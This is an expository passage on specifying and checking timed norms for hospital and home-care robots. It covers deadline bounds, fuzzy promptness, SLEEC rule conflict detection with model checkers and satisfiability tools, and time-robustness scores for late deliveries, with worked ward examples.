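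Even with clean data, the tightest bound may be a poor choice. At s = 8, the third delivery complied with no margin, and a delay of a few seconds at the lift would have made it late. Asarin and colleagues acknowledge that tightness conflicts with robustness, and suggest showing the designer the possible compromises.

The same applies to norms with several vague words. "If the robot gets loud, it should soon be quiet again for a while" has three unknowns: how loud, how soon and how long. Asarin and colleagues test a formula of this form on an artificial signal. The result is a surface of trade-offs, where a stricter noise limit may require more time to settle. Their exact method took 84 seconds with 16 sample points and did not finish within 10 minutes with 32. An approximate search, which generalizes binary search to several dimensions, handled all 1,024. Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos, in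 *Mining parametric temporal logic properties in model-based design for cyber-physical systems*, instead search a model of the system for parameter ranges where the property fails. This would show the ward which promises the robot is liable to break.

### Degrees of promptness

Under a 10-minute limit, a delivery at minute 11 counts the same as one at minute 60. Fuzzy logic lets a statement be true to a degree between 0 and 1, which a membership function assigns. Assadi and Inverardi (2026) apply fuzzy logic to SLEEC rules, a format for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*. In their example, a care robot should open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but should open them even then if the user is highly distressed. They grade clothing by the user's preferences, and distress by age, blood pressure, temperature and heart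 rate.

They do not grade time. The curtain rule has no deadline, and the action remains a plain yes or no. But one of their membership functions, a trapezoid that rises, stays at 1 and falls again, fits "promptly" well. For a delivery after *t* minutes only the falling side matters:

prompt(t) = max(0, min(1, (15 − t) / 10)).

Delivery is fully prompt up to minute 5 and not prompt at all from minute 15. Deliveries at minutes 6, 7 and 8 score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the late one scores 0.2. If "always" takes the lowest score, as fuzzy "and" usually does, the whole shift scores 0.2, so one outlier again decides the result.

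The ward now has to justify two numbers, 5 and 15, instead of one. It also returns to a fixed deadline whenever it needs a yes-or-no verdict. "Prompt to degree at least 0.5" means exactly "within 10 minutes", and any other cut-off above 0 gives a different fixed deadline. The scale is useful only if something else uses the degrees, such as a planner that must choose which of two patients will wait, or a score for lateness.

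Assadi and Inverardi convert their degrees into a verdict, and their cut-off shows how arbitrary this step can be. They treat distress above 0.6 as high because, they say, the "high" rules dominate there, and they give 0.635 as an example. Their formula averages the typical values of the rules, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high, weighted by how strongly each rule applies. If only those two levels apply, 0.635 means 55 percent medium and 45 percent high, so the "medium" rules still dominate.

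### How long people will wait for a robot

The remaining way to choose a number is to study the people who wait. In *How quickly should communication robots respond?*, Shiwa, Kanda and colleagues (2008) studied response times for robots that converse in natural language. They first compared users' preferences for different response times, then tested a "conversational filler", a signal that the robot is about to respond. In the journal version, Shiwa and colleagues (2009) report that preference was highest at a delay of one second and levelled off at two, and that a filler reduced the bad impression made by a long delay. They recommend a response within two seconds.

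That figure matches the "two second rule" for computer systems, which *Subtle Reaction and Response Time Effects in Human-Robot Touch Interaction* (Shiomi, Minato and Ishiguro, 2017) set out to test on people touching an android. But a peak at one second would mean that a robot can also answer too fast. A norm for replies would then need a lower limit too, and the rising side of the trapezoid would be useful after all. Shiwa and colleagues' own summary is less clear on this, since it also describes impressions as unchanged up to one second.

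These results concern pauses in conversation, and a trip from the pharmacy takes minutes. They bear on the ward mainly by suggesting that "promptly" covers two norms:

G(request → (F≤2s answer ∧ F≤10min deliver)).

The robot can say "I'm on my way" within two seconds even when the medicine will take ten minutes to arrive. The filler result suggests that this would make the wait easier to bear, although extrapolating from seconds to minutes is uncertain.

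Handing over the medicine has its own timing. In *Specifying and Synthesizing Human-Robot Handovers*, Kshirsagar, Kress-Gazit and Hoffman generate a controller from STL formulas, with formal guarantees on how long each phase of the handover takes. Users can change the timing by changing the formula, without tuning the controller. To find parameters likely to lead to successful handovers, they used a public database of handovers between people. This again estimates parameters from behaviour, with the advantage that the behaviour is not the robot's own. But the database shows what works between two people, and a patient may want a robot arm to move more slowly.

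Funakoshi, Nakano and colleagues (2010), in *Non-humanlike Spoken Dialogue*, report evidence from two experiments that users' preferred response timing varies and that quick, humanlike turn-taking matters less than designers might expect. Shiwa and colleagues worked in Japan, so a hospital elsewhere would be wise to repeat the measurement before adopting the number.

An average hides this variation. Suppose five patients would tolerate waits of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 22 minutes. The average is 10, but a robot that always took 10 minutes would annoy three of the five. To satisfy four of them, the ward has to set the limit at 6 minutes. The data can show how many patients each limit would annoy, but the ward has to decide how many is acceptable.

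For urgent medicine, patience is the wrong thing to measure. A patient may be content to wait half an hour for a drug that she needs in three minutes, so that limit should come from a doctor. The norm then splits by urgency:

G((request ∧ urgent) → F≤3 deliver) ∧ G((request ∧ ¬urgent) → F≤10 deliver).

If the smallest bound that the robot can guarantee is 5 minutes, a nurse will have to carry the urgent doses.

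## Checking a set of timed norms for conflicts

Two norms with sensible time bounds can still be impossible to keep together. Suppose the ward adds a rule that the robot must not enter for 15 minutes after lights-out. Let lights-out be minute 0, and assume that the robot brings each medicine from outside and delivers it in the minute it enters. The two norms are then

G(request → F≤10 enter) and G(lights-out → G≤15 ¬enter).

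The ban covers minutes 0 to 15, and a request at minute *r* must be met between *r* and *r* + 10. If the ban covers that whole window, the robot must break one of the norms. The last column of the table assumes the 4-minute trip from the pharmacy.

| Request at minute | When both norms allow delivery | Robot with a 4-minute trip |
|---|---|---|
| −11 or earlier | throughout the window | can comply |
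| −10 to −5 | only before lights-out | can comply if it leaves early enough |
| −4 to −1 | only before lights-out | arrives too late |
| 0 to 5 | never | cannot comply |
| 6 to 15 | from minute 16 | can comply |
| 16 or later | throughout the window | can comply |

A program that only looks for a trace satisfying both formulas will miss the conflict, because a night without requests satisfies both. It has to check what happens after a patient makes a request.

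### The SLEEC rule language

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, define a language for SLEEC rules that lawyers and ethicists can write without knowing temporal logic. A rule has the form "when trigger then response". Triggers and responses are events, such as a request. Conditions refer to measures, which are values that the robot can read at any moment, such as the room temperature. Three more words complete the language:

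- *Within* sets a deadline, as in "when Request then EnterWard within 10 minutes". After *not*, it sets the length of a ban, as in "when LightsOut then not EnterWard within 15 minutes". Every ban needs a time limit, because otherwise it would disable the event permanently.
- *Unless* adds an exception, which cancels the response or replaces it. If several exceptions apply, the last one counts.
- *Otherwise* gives a fallback for a missed deadline, which is a simple repair duty.

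Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, give a pair of conflicting rules for a home-care robot. With shorter event names, they are:

1. When Fall then Call within 2 minutes, unless level > 4 then Call.
2. When Fall and level < 2 then not Call within 2 minutes.

*Call* means calling emergency support, and *level* is the severity of the emergency. For falls up to level 4, the first rule translates to G((fall ∧ level ≤ 4) → F≤2 call). The second rule is G((fall ∧ level < 2) → G≤2 ¬call). After a fall at level 1, the robot must call within 2 minutes but must not call during those 2 minutes.

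The first rule's exception, which covers the most serious falls, has a separate problem, because its response has no time limit. Under the semantics of Getir Yaman and colleagues, the robot may call at any later time. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives the language a second semantics, in which a missing limit means zero, so the robot must call immediately.

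### Conflicts as deadlocks

Getir Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into tock-CSP, a timed version of the process algebra CSP (communicating sequential processes). A tock-CSP process describes which events can happen next. The special event *tock* marks the passage of one time unit, here a second. The process for the delivery rule waits for a request, allows at most 600 tocks before the robot enters, then starts again. The process for the ban refuses entry for 900 tocks after lights-out.

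The model checker FDR tests two rules by running their processes in parallel, synchronised on shared events. If they reach a state where neither an event nor a tock can happen, the rules conflict, and FDR returns the trace that led there. For the ward, one such trace is LightsOut, 120 tocks, Request, 600 tocks. The delivery process then allows no more time to pass, while the ban still blocks entry. A second test checks for states where time can pass but no other event can ever happen.

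One published trace comes from a firefighting drone. The drone must fly home within 1 minute if its battery is critical and the air is below 25 degrees, but must not fly home for 5 minutes after sounding an alarm. The trace contains the battery warning, a temperature of 20, 13 tocks, the alarm and 47 more tocks. After these 60 tocks, the minute has run out, but the ban on flying home has more than four minutes left.

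For the two rules about falls, the trace consists of the fall, two readings of level 1 (one for each rule) and a run of tocks. Kleijwegt and colleagues report this as a conflict, but under the published definitions a call at exactly 2 minutes would satisfy both rules. A ban ends right after its last tock, and a response with the same deadline is still on time at that instant. In the semantics of Feng and colleagues, both windows include their last instant, so the conflict is certain.

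The pairwise test compares only rules that share an event. If the delivery rule used *Deliver* and the ban used *EnterWard*, the checker would skip the pair, because nothing in the rules connects delivering with entering the ward.

### Conflicts as unsatisfiable formulas

Feng and colleagues translate the whole rule set into first-order logic, where each occurrence of an event is an object with a time. The delivery rule becomes "for every request *r* there is an entry *e* with r.time ≤ e.time ≤ r.time + 10". Each request gets its own deadline, so the translation can handle overlapping requests. In the published tock-CSP translation, the delivery process does not accept a second request until the robot has answered the first.

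Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, passes the formulas to a satisfiability checker, which searches for a trace that makes them all true. It tests for three main problems:

- A rule has a *vacuous conflict* if no trace that keeps every rule contains its trigger. The tool adds the trigger as a fact and searches for a trace. For example, no trace with a request can satisfy both "open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request" and "do not open them within 40 minutes of a request".
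- A rule has a *situational conflict* if, after some history without violations, triggering it makes a violation unavoidable whatever the robot does next.
- A rule is *redundant* if the other rules already imply it. The tool removes the rule and searches for a trace that breaks it while keeping the rest.

Of the two rules about falls, the second has a vacuous conflict because every fall that triggers it also triggers the first. The first has only a situational conflict because the robot can obey it after a fall at level 3. The two ward rules also have a situational conflict.

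*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends fixing vacuous conflicts first, because any situation that triggers a rule with such a conflict is also a situational conflict. It recommends fixing redundancies last, because they are the least serious and conflicts affect them.

Redundancy can involve more than two rules, and a pairwise test cannot find such cases. Suppose the robot must signal as soon as someone asks it to open the curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of signalling. A third rule, to open them within 30 minutes of the request, is then redundant. It would not be redundant if the robot had 40 minutes after signalling instead of 20.

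Situational conflicts are harder to detect because the tool has to find a history for which every continuation fails. Feng and colleagues simplify the search by looking for a required response that is banned for its entire remaining window. Every conflict found this way is genuine, but the method misses "transitive" conflicts, in which no ban blocks the required response directly. If the ward's rules kept the name *Deliver* and added "when Deliver then EnterWard", the conflict after lights-out would probably be transitive, because no ban mentions *Deliver*. Using *EnterWard* in both rules is safer.

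### What the checks found

| Study | Rules | Conflicts | Redundancies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getir Yaman and colleagues, firefighting drone | 17 | 8 | 22 | not reported |
| Getir Yaman and colleagues, dressing robot | 21 | 3 | 6 | up to 2,300 seconds |
| Feng and colleagues, nine systems | 233 | 20 | 8 | under 50 seconds per system |

All three conflicts for the dressing robot arose because experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's capabilities. The 20 conflicts in the larger study were all situational. Each involved two or three rules and depended on particular values of two or three of the 20 to 33 measures, which makes such conflicts hard to find by reading. There were no vacuous conflicts, probably because people had reviewed the rules manually before the check. The people who wrote and reviewed the rules were co-authors of the paper, but they worked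 separately from the tool's developers.

LEGOS-SLEEC also found 38 cases where the rules failed to prevent something undesirable, nearly twice the number of conflicts. Sixty percent of the repairs in the study added a rule.

Checking norms in tock-CSP becomes slow when deadlines are long, because the model checker has to count every second and the measures can change at each one. When Getir Yaman and colleagues doubled all the deadlines for the dressing robot, the longest analysis rose from 2,300 to 5,517 seconds. With deadlines four times their original length, it took over five hours, and with deadlines eight times their original length, the redundancy check on the full set did not finish within six hours. A norm about a whole night would need a time unit longer than a second.

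### A repair that leaves the conflict in place

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict between two norms for ALMI, a home robot that helps people with mild impairments. When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within 2 minutes. When it finds someone on the floor who does not assent to a call, it must not call during the next 4 minutes.

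The paper reports a conflict if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. The figure should be two minutes under the printed rules, because an alarm at minute 3 allows a call until minute 5, and the ban on calling ends at minute 4. The proposed repair shortens the ban to one minute, so a robot can always call in time if the alarm comes after the fall.

The events can also happen in the other order. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0 and the person falls 90 seconds later, before the robot has called. The robot must call by minute 2, but the shortened ban lasts until minute 2.5. This is the same pattern as the drone's alarm, so the deadlock test would still report a conflict. Shortening the ban further would not remove the conflict, since the person may fall only seconds before the smoke alarm's deadline.

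The ban needs an exception for an active smoke alarm. Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm priority when they describe the robot's software, but they leave the exception out of their revised rule. The ward's ban causes the same problem when a request comes shortly before lights-out. The robot can at least deliver early in that case, because lights-out is at a fixed time, whereas a fall can happen at any time.

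### Checking a design and enforcing the rules

Even if a set of rules is consistent, a particular robot may still break them. Calinescu and colleagues also checked a design for ALMI in which the robot finished its current task before responding to an emergency. The rule required a call within 4 minutes of finding someone on the floor. In the counterexample, the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal when the person falls. Three tocks, each representing a minute, pass before it abandons the task, and two more pass before it calls. The call is therefore a minute late, and the engineers have to change the design.

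Such a check can also find conflicts that the pairwise test misses. The dressing robot of Getir Yaman and colleagues must call support within 1 minute of a fall, if the user assents. If the user abandons dressing, the robot must give them 2 minutes to agree to another attempt before it calls support. The pairwise test finds no conflict, because the user might agree in time and end the wait. But the robot cannot make the user agree, and the design check found a trace in which the robot cannot meet both limits. An expert chose to relax the 1-minute deadline in the design, but the printed rule about falls has the same limit, so a slower design would break that rule.

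Both checks examine a model of the robot's software. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) instead describe a program that enforces the rules while the robot works. It monitors the robot and its surroundings, evaluates the rules in a formal model, and changes the robot's behaviour when the rules require it. They tested it with nine rules for a humanoid robot that guides patients through exercises, in simulation and on a real robot, and found negligible overhead.

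Their version of the language has "within … otherwise" for deadlines with fallbacks, and adds "after" for a minimum delay. For example, the robot shows the next exercise after 1 minute of rest. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them instead, and if they have a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. An earlier paper, *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (2026), used firefighting drones as its example. In both versions, operators can add or remove rules while the system runs. A new rule can conflict with the old ones, so operators should repeat the conflict check each time they add one. The first-order check is fast enough for this, since it takes under a minute for a few dozen rules.

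### Explaining a conflict to the people who wrote the rules

The lawyer or ethicist who wrote a rule has to decide how to change it, and a trace with 120 tocks is little help. Kleijwegt and colleagues give the trace, the rules and a description of the robot to a language model. The model describes the scenario in ordinary language, identifies the two rules that conflict and suggests two repairs.

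Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tested the tool, with 25 minutes per task. With the language model, both groups resolved all four problems in their rule sets, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25. Without it, each group resolved two of four. Both groups used the language model first and worked by hand second, so fatigue may explain some of the difference. Some of the model's suggestions contained syntax errors. A wrong suggestion is not very dangerous if the experts run the conflict check again, but the check doesn't show whether the new rule still means what they intended.

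### Problems that a conflict check misses

A set of rules without conflicts can still contain a wrong time bound. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of body sensors that must stop tracking a patient outdoors when the patient restricts consent. The rule sets no time limit on this ban, so if a missing limit means zero, as in Feng and colleagues, tracking may resume a moment later. LEGOS-SLEEC reported a conflict between the ban and a rule that requires tracking within 300 seconds of its start, but the length of the ban is a separate mistake.

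Exceptions can go wrong in the same way. The dressing robot's rule about falls ends with "unless emergency" and gives no response for that case. This was meant to let the robot call without assent in an emergency. Under the language's semantics, however, the last exception cancels the duty, so the robot need not call at all. The check accepts the rule because a cancelled duty cannot conflict with another norm.

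The rules also assume that the robot can read every measure immediately and correctly. ALMI's ban on calling applied to anyone who did not assent, including someone unconscious. LEGOS-SLEEC can detect this problem if the designers state that the robot must be able to summon help for an unresponsive person. The repair adds a measure for responsiveness, which the robot must then have a way to detect, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

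Finally, the robot's speed can create conflicts that do not appear in the rules. Suppose patients in beds 4 and 7 both ask for medicine at minute 0, and the robot can carry only one dose at a time. It reaches bed 4 at minute 4, returns to the pharmacy at minute 8 and reaches bed 7 at minute 12, two minutes late. The rules for the two beds share no events, so the pairwise checker never compares them.

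The designer can express the travel time as another rule, "when DeliverBed4 then not DeliverBed7 within 7 minutes", with a matching rule for the opposite order. A delivery to bed 4 at minute 4 then blocks delivery to bed 7 until after minute 11. Bed 7's medicine is due by minute 10, so the checker reports a conflict. The ward should mark these rules as physical limits so that nobody tries to resolve the conflict by shortening the 7 minutes.

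## Scoring a missed deadline

F≤10 *deliver* is false for every late delivery, so a planner choosing between two late plans needs a score that distinguishes them. A simple test of any such score is whether it reflects the three-minute delay of the delivery at minute 13.

### Metres instead of minutes

The standard score for STL is space robustness, which measures how far a signal is from the threshold at which the formula changes truth value. Tumova and colleagues define it recursively. Basic conditions have the form μ ≥ 0, where μ is a function of what the robot measures. Write ρ(φ, t) for the score of φ at time t:

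- ρ(μ ≥ 0, t) is the value of μ at time t.
- ρ(¬φ, t) is −ρ(φ, t).
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) is the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t), and "or" takes the larger.
- ρ(F≤n φ, t) is the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t to t + n.
- ρ(G≤n φ, t) is the minimum over the same times.

A positive score means that the formula holds, and a negative score means that it does not.

Suppose the robot counts as delivering when it is within 1 metre of the bed, so μ = 1 − distance. If the closest it gets by minute 10 is 30 metres, F≤10 scores 1 − 30 = −29. A second robot gets as close as 2 metres at minute 5, is sent away, and returns to deliver at minute 60. It scores 1 − 2 = −1. The second robot scores better despite delivering 50 minutes late, because the score depends only on how close each robot came to the bed by minute 10.

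The unit makes more sense for the quiet norm. If the limit is 40 decibels and the loudest moment of the night reaches 43, the score is −3 decibels. But a plan that comes close in space is often useless. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2022) gives the example of a robot that must handle an object in a fixed region. Extra time helps more there than a looser distance limit, as it does when a patient is waiting for medicine.

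### Shifting events in time

Time robustness measures how far events could shift in time before a formula changes truth value. In *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications*, Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2021) use a definition they credit to Donzé and Maler (2010). Let χ(p, t) be +1 if p is true at time t and −1 if it is false.

- The right time robustness θ⁺(p, t) is χ(p, t) times the largest d for which p keeps its truth value from t to t + d.
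- The left time robustness θ⁻(p, t) is χ(p, t) times the largest d for which p keeps its truth value from t − d to t.

Larger formulas combine these values with the same minimum and maximum rules as before. In the example trace, *deliver* is false from minute 0 to minute 12. At minute 10 it stays false for 2 more minutes, so its value is −2, and its value is lower at earlier minutes. F≤10 takes the maximum, so the right time robustness is −2, even though the robot was 3 minutes late.

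The size of the score is the largest shift that leaves the verdict unchanged. If the delivery moves 2 minutes earlier, to minute 11, it is still late. In continuous time, every shift of less than 3 minutes leaves it late, but there is no largest such shift, because any shift below 3 minutes can be made slightly longer and remain below 3. Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with the supremum, the smallest number that no such shift exceeds, in *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022). Here the supremum is 3, so the score is −3.

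The missing minute matters most near the deadline. With one state per minute, deliveries at minutes 10 and 11 both score 0, although the first is just in time and the second is just too late. A positive or negative score always matches the verdict, but a score of 0 can occur with either verdict.

The left time robustness of the late delivery depends on the past. If nobody delivered anything before the request, it is −∞, because no delay could bring a delivery into the window. If the program counts back only to the start of the trace, it is 0. The left score is more useful for a robot that is on time. Suppose the robot delivers at minute 7, and replace *deliver* with the lasting condition *has-medicine*. At minute 10 this has been true for 3 minutes, so the left score is 3, and the robot could have taken 3 minutes longer. For this norm, the left score gives the time to spare and the right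 score gives the lateness. (The 2022 paper swaps the two names, since a condition that lasts further to the right lets the signal move to the left.)

To measure lateness, a program should evaluate F≤10 *deliver* separately at each request, not the whole norm G(*request* → F≤10 *deliver*), which scores 0 on the example trace. The implication means ¬*request* ∨ F≤10 *deliver*, and "or" takes the larger value. Since *request* is true for only one minute, ¬*request* scores 0 at minute 0, which is larger than the −2 for F≤10 *deliver*.

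### Early and late at once

The left and right scores are each valid only if all events shift in the same direction. Suppose a robot or a nurse must be in a patient's room. At noon the robot has been there for 2 minutes and is about to leave, while the nurse has been there for 1 minute and will stay for 2 more. The left and right scores are both 2. But if the robot runs 1 minute early and the nurse 2 minutes late, neither is in the room at noon.

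In *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications*, Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) use an example of this form to motivate a combined score. For a single proposition, this score is χ times the largest d for which the truth value stays the same from t − d to t + d. The robot's value is 0 and the nurse's is 1, so the combined score is 1. They prove that the verdict cannot change if each proposition shifts earlier or later by at most the size of this score. The late delivery has a combined score of −2, provided that *deliver* was also false at all times before the request.

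### Scores from timestamps

*Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues, 2026) defines a score for logs of timestamped events. When the window opens at the request, an event's score is the deadline minus its arrival time. An "eventually" formula takes the highest score among the events. The late delivery, which arrives at time 13 with a deadline of 10, therefore scores 10 − 13 = −3.

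| Delivery at minute | Right score, one state per minute | Right score, continuous time | Timestamp score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 13 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| never, and the record ends at minute 60 | −50 | −50 | −∞ |

The table scores F≤10 *deliver* from the request, with *deliver* true only at the moment of delivery. In the last row, the two rightmost scores depend on when the recording stops. If it stopped at minute 12, a robot that never delivered would score −2 in discrete time, the same as the late robot. The timestamp score distinguishes a late delivery from a missing one. It is also −3 for the whole norm, because a recorded request scores +∞ instead of 0.

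If the window doesn't open immediately, the score is the time between the action and the nearer end of the window. Silvetti and colleagues mention a rule that a patient's blood pressure must be measured between 10 and 20 minutes after an injection. Measurements after 11, 15 and 17 minutes score 1, 5 and 3, respectively, and a measurement in the middle of the window scores highest.

They also prove that the score changes by at most the sum of the changes in the timestamps. Suppose the recorded times of the request and the delivery are each wrong by up to a minute. If the recorded score is −3, the true score is at most −1, and the robot was certainly late. If the recorded score is −1, the robot might have been on time.

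### Planning for the largest time margin

A robot can also use time robustness before it moves, by choosing the plan with the largest margin. Methods that improve a plan through small adjustments don't work well here, because the score jumps in whole steps. Rodionova and colleagues instead translate the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The robot's motion and its conditions must also be linear. The 2021 version works as follows:

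1. For each condition and time step, a variable z is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Linear constraints tie z to the robot's position.
2. Two counters run backwards from the end of the plan. One counts how long the condition stays true: c¹(t) = (c¹(t+1) + 1) · z(t). The other counts how long it stays false, as a negative number: c⁰(t) = (c⁰(t+1) − 1) · (1 − z(t)).
3. The right time robustness is c¹(t) + c⁰(t) − χ(t), since the counters include the present step and the definition does not.
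4. Further whole-number variables encode the minimum and maximum rules, and a solver looks for the motor commands that give the highest score.

For the late delivery, the second counter is −3 at minute 10, because it counts minutes 10, 11 and 12. Step 3 then changes it to −2, which removes a minute from the lateness the program had already computed.

In the first case study, a drone had to stay at a height of at least 20 from step 20 to step 30 and at most 10 from step 60 to step 70. The solver took 0.34 seconds to find the best plan, which had a right score of 23, so the drone could start up to 23 steps early and still comply. In the second case study, two robots took turns watching an area and recharging. The solver took 49.69 seconds to find the best margin, which was 14 steps, but only 2.12 seconds when Rodionova and colleagues asked for a plan with a margin of 5. Ward staff who would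 be satisfied with 5 minutes to spare should therefore request that margin rather than the largest possible one.

The choice of score changes what the robot does. In the 2023 study, a robot had to reach zone A between steps 10 and 14 and zone B between steps 19 and 23. Rodionova and colleagues computed one plan for each objective:

| Margin that the plan maximizes | Tolerated early shift | Tolerated delay | Combined score | Computation time |
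|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early shift | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.95 s |
| Delay | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.78 s |
| Both directions | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12.36 s |

The plan in the first row reaches zone B at step 23, the last step allowed, and then stays there, so a delay of one step would make it miss the deadline. Because a delivery robot is more likely to be delayed than to start early, it should maximize the delay its plan can tolerate, which means reaching both zones as soon as possible.

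These programs grow with the number of time steps, and an eight-hour shift has 28,800 one-second steps. *Time-Robust Path Planning with Piece-Wise Linear Trajectory for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Le, Noorani and colleagues, 2024) represents a path by timestamped waypoints joined by straight lines, so the size of its program depends on the number of waypoints instead of the length of the shift. However, a straight segment counts as outside a region only if it lies entirely beyond one of the region's edges, so the planner can reject a path that passes around a corner without entering the region.

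A delay can also coincide with an error in position. Suppose the robot must come within 2 metres of the bed by minute 10, and its plan puts it 1.5 metres away at minutes 6 and 7, 1 metre away at minutes 8 and 9, and at the bed from minute 10. It could be 2 metres off course or 4 minutes behind schedule, but not both, because a 4-minute delay leaves it 1.5 metres away at minute 10, with room for only 0.5 metres of error. *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) replaces the single number with the set of best combinations, which here are 2 metres with no delay, 1 metre with 2 minutes, and 0.5 metres with 4 minutes. This helps to compare plans that comply, but the set is empty for every violation, including the late delivery, so it cannot grade lateness.

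### One hopeless deadline hides the rest

Suppose a lift failure makes one delivery 40 minutes late whatever the robot does. Under the minimum rule, the shift's score in continuous time is −40 whether the other deliveries are on time or 39 minutes late. A planner can therefore maximize this score and still make the other patients wait.

Buyukkocak and Aksaray show that this happens in practice. They gave a robot three tasks: stay at x ≥ 5 from step 15 to step 25, reach x ≤ −5 between steps 35 and 45, and reach x ≥ 5 again between steps 75 and 85. The robot could not do them all on time. The plan with the greatest time robustness failed all three, because it reduced the worst delay by letting delays build up in the other tasks.

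Averaging the time robustness over the window does not solve the problem. If a robot leaves a required area shortly before the deadline and never returns, the values for those last steps depend on how long the mission continues. A long mission makes them so negative that they outweigh the robot's earlier compliance.

### Stretching the windows

Buyukkocak and Aksaray propose temporal relaxation as an alternative, which measures how far each time window must change for the plan to succeed. For "eventually", the window grows until it includes a success. For "always", it shrinks from both ends until it excludes the failures. The score is the number of steps added or removed, divided by the largest change the designer allows. It is 0 if the original window is enough and 1 if the change exceeds the limit, in which case the planner drops the task. The score of a conjunction is the average of its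 parts' scores instead of the worst one.

The window from minute 0 to minute 10 contains 11 steps and has to grow by 3 to include the late delivery. If the designer allows it to grow by up to its own length, the score is 3/11, or about 0.27. A delivery at minute 10 scores 0 and one at minute 11 scores 1/11, so the score now distinguishes a near miss from a longer delay.

On the three tasks above, the planner that minimized this score dropped the first task and completed the other two on time, which gave it a score of 0.33 for one dropped task out of three. It took 2.3 seconds, compared with 59.8 for the planner that maximized time robustness. In another test, the robot had to visit region A between steps 32 and 42, stay in region C from 47 to 67, and visit region B between 77 and 87, but no plan met all three windows.

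| What the planner optimizes | Visit to A | Stay in C | Visit to B | Relaxation score | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal relaxation | 4 steps early | 6 steps short | 2 steps late | 0.277 | 39.2 s |
| Right time robustness | on time | 14 steps short | 8 steps late | 0.465 | 1,118.6 s |
| Left time robustness | 11 steps early | 8 steps short | on time | 0.461 | 632.9 s |

The first planner naturally does best on the score it optimizes. But its plan also has the smallest total deviation, 12 steps compared with 22 and 19.

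Temporal relaxation can extend a window in both directions, which is a drawback when the tasks are norms. A dose that arrived 2 minutes before the request would count as a delivery that was 2 minutes early. The relaxation τ in time window temporal logic avoids this because it moves only the deadline. Each window has its own τ, so the designer can still choose to add up the τ values or take the largest.

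Interruptions are a worse problem. Shrinking the interval slightly from its start removes a noise at the beginning of the night, but removing a noise in the middle means giving up half the night, which exceeds the limit. With one state per minute from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., a beep at 10 p.m. scores 1/481, while the same beep at 2 a.m. scores 1, as much as noise all night.

For an outer "always", the score again takes the worst value instead of an average. The permitted formulas also cannot join a plain condition to a temporal operator, which rules out *request* → F≤10 *deliver*. A planner given the requests in advance can list each delivery as a separate task with its own time window, and the score then averages over all of them.

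### Two schedules that the scores rank differently

Suppose the patients in beds 1 and 2 ask for medicine at minute 0, and those in beds 3 and 4 ask at minute 30. In schedule A, the patient in bed 1 gets the medicine at minute 30, which is 20 minutes late, and the other three deliveries are on time. In schedule B, the robot carries two doses at a time and reaches beds 1 and 2 at minute 16 and beds 3 and 4 at minute 46, so all four deliveries are 6 minutes late.

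| Score | Schedule A | Schedule B | Better schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of late deliveries | 1 | 4 | A |
| Total lateness in minutes | 20 | 24 | A |
| Minutes with at least one delivery overdue | 20 | 12 | B |
| Greatest lateness in minutes | 20 | 6 | B |
| Temporal relaxation, with a limit of 11 minutes | 0.25 | 0.55 | A |

Which schedule is better depends on what the deadline protects.

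The **number of violations** suits norms for which all the harm happens at the deadline. A sedative that must arrive before the patient leaves for surgery is useless afterwards, whether it is 1 minute late or 20. It is a bad score for ordinary medicine, because once the deadline has passed, further delay doesn't make the robot's score worse.

**Total lateness** suits norms where each minute of waiting does about the same harm to each patient, as with mild pain relief. It scores one patient who waits 24 extra minutes the same as four who wait 6 extra minutes each. If some doses are more urgent, the designer can weight their minutes more heavily.

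**Total time in violation** suits maintenance obligations. If two robots make noise in the same corridor for the same 5 minutes, the patients lose 5 minutes of sleep, not 10. A beep also counts the same at 10 p.m. as at 2 a.m., unlike under temporal relaxation. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen et al., 2025) adds an operator to STL that counts the time steps at which a formula is true and compares the count with a threshold. It can express a norm such as "be noisy for at most 5 minutes in total during the night", and the robot can use those 5 minutes in one long noise or many short ones. Time in violation is less suitable for deliveries, because while one dose is overdue, a second overdue dose adds nothing to the score, even though a second patient is waiting.

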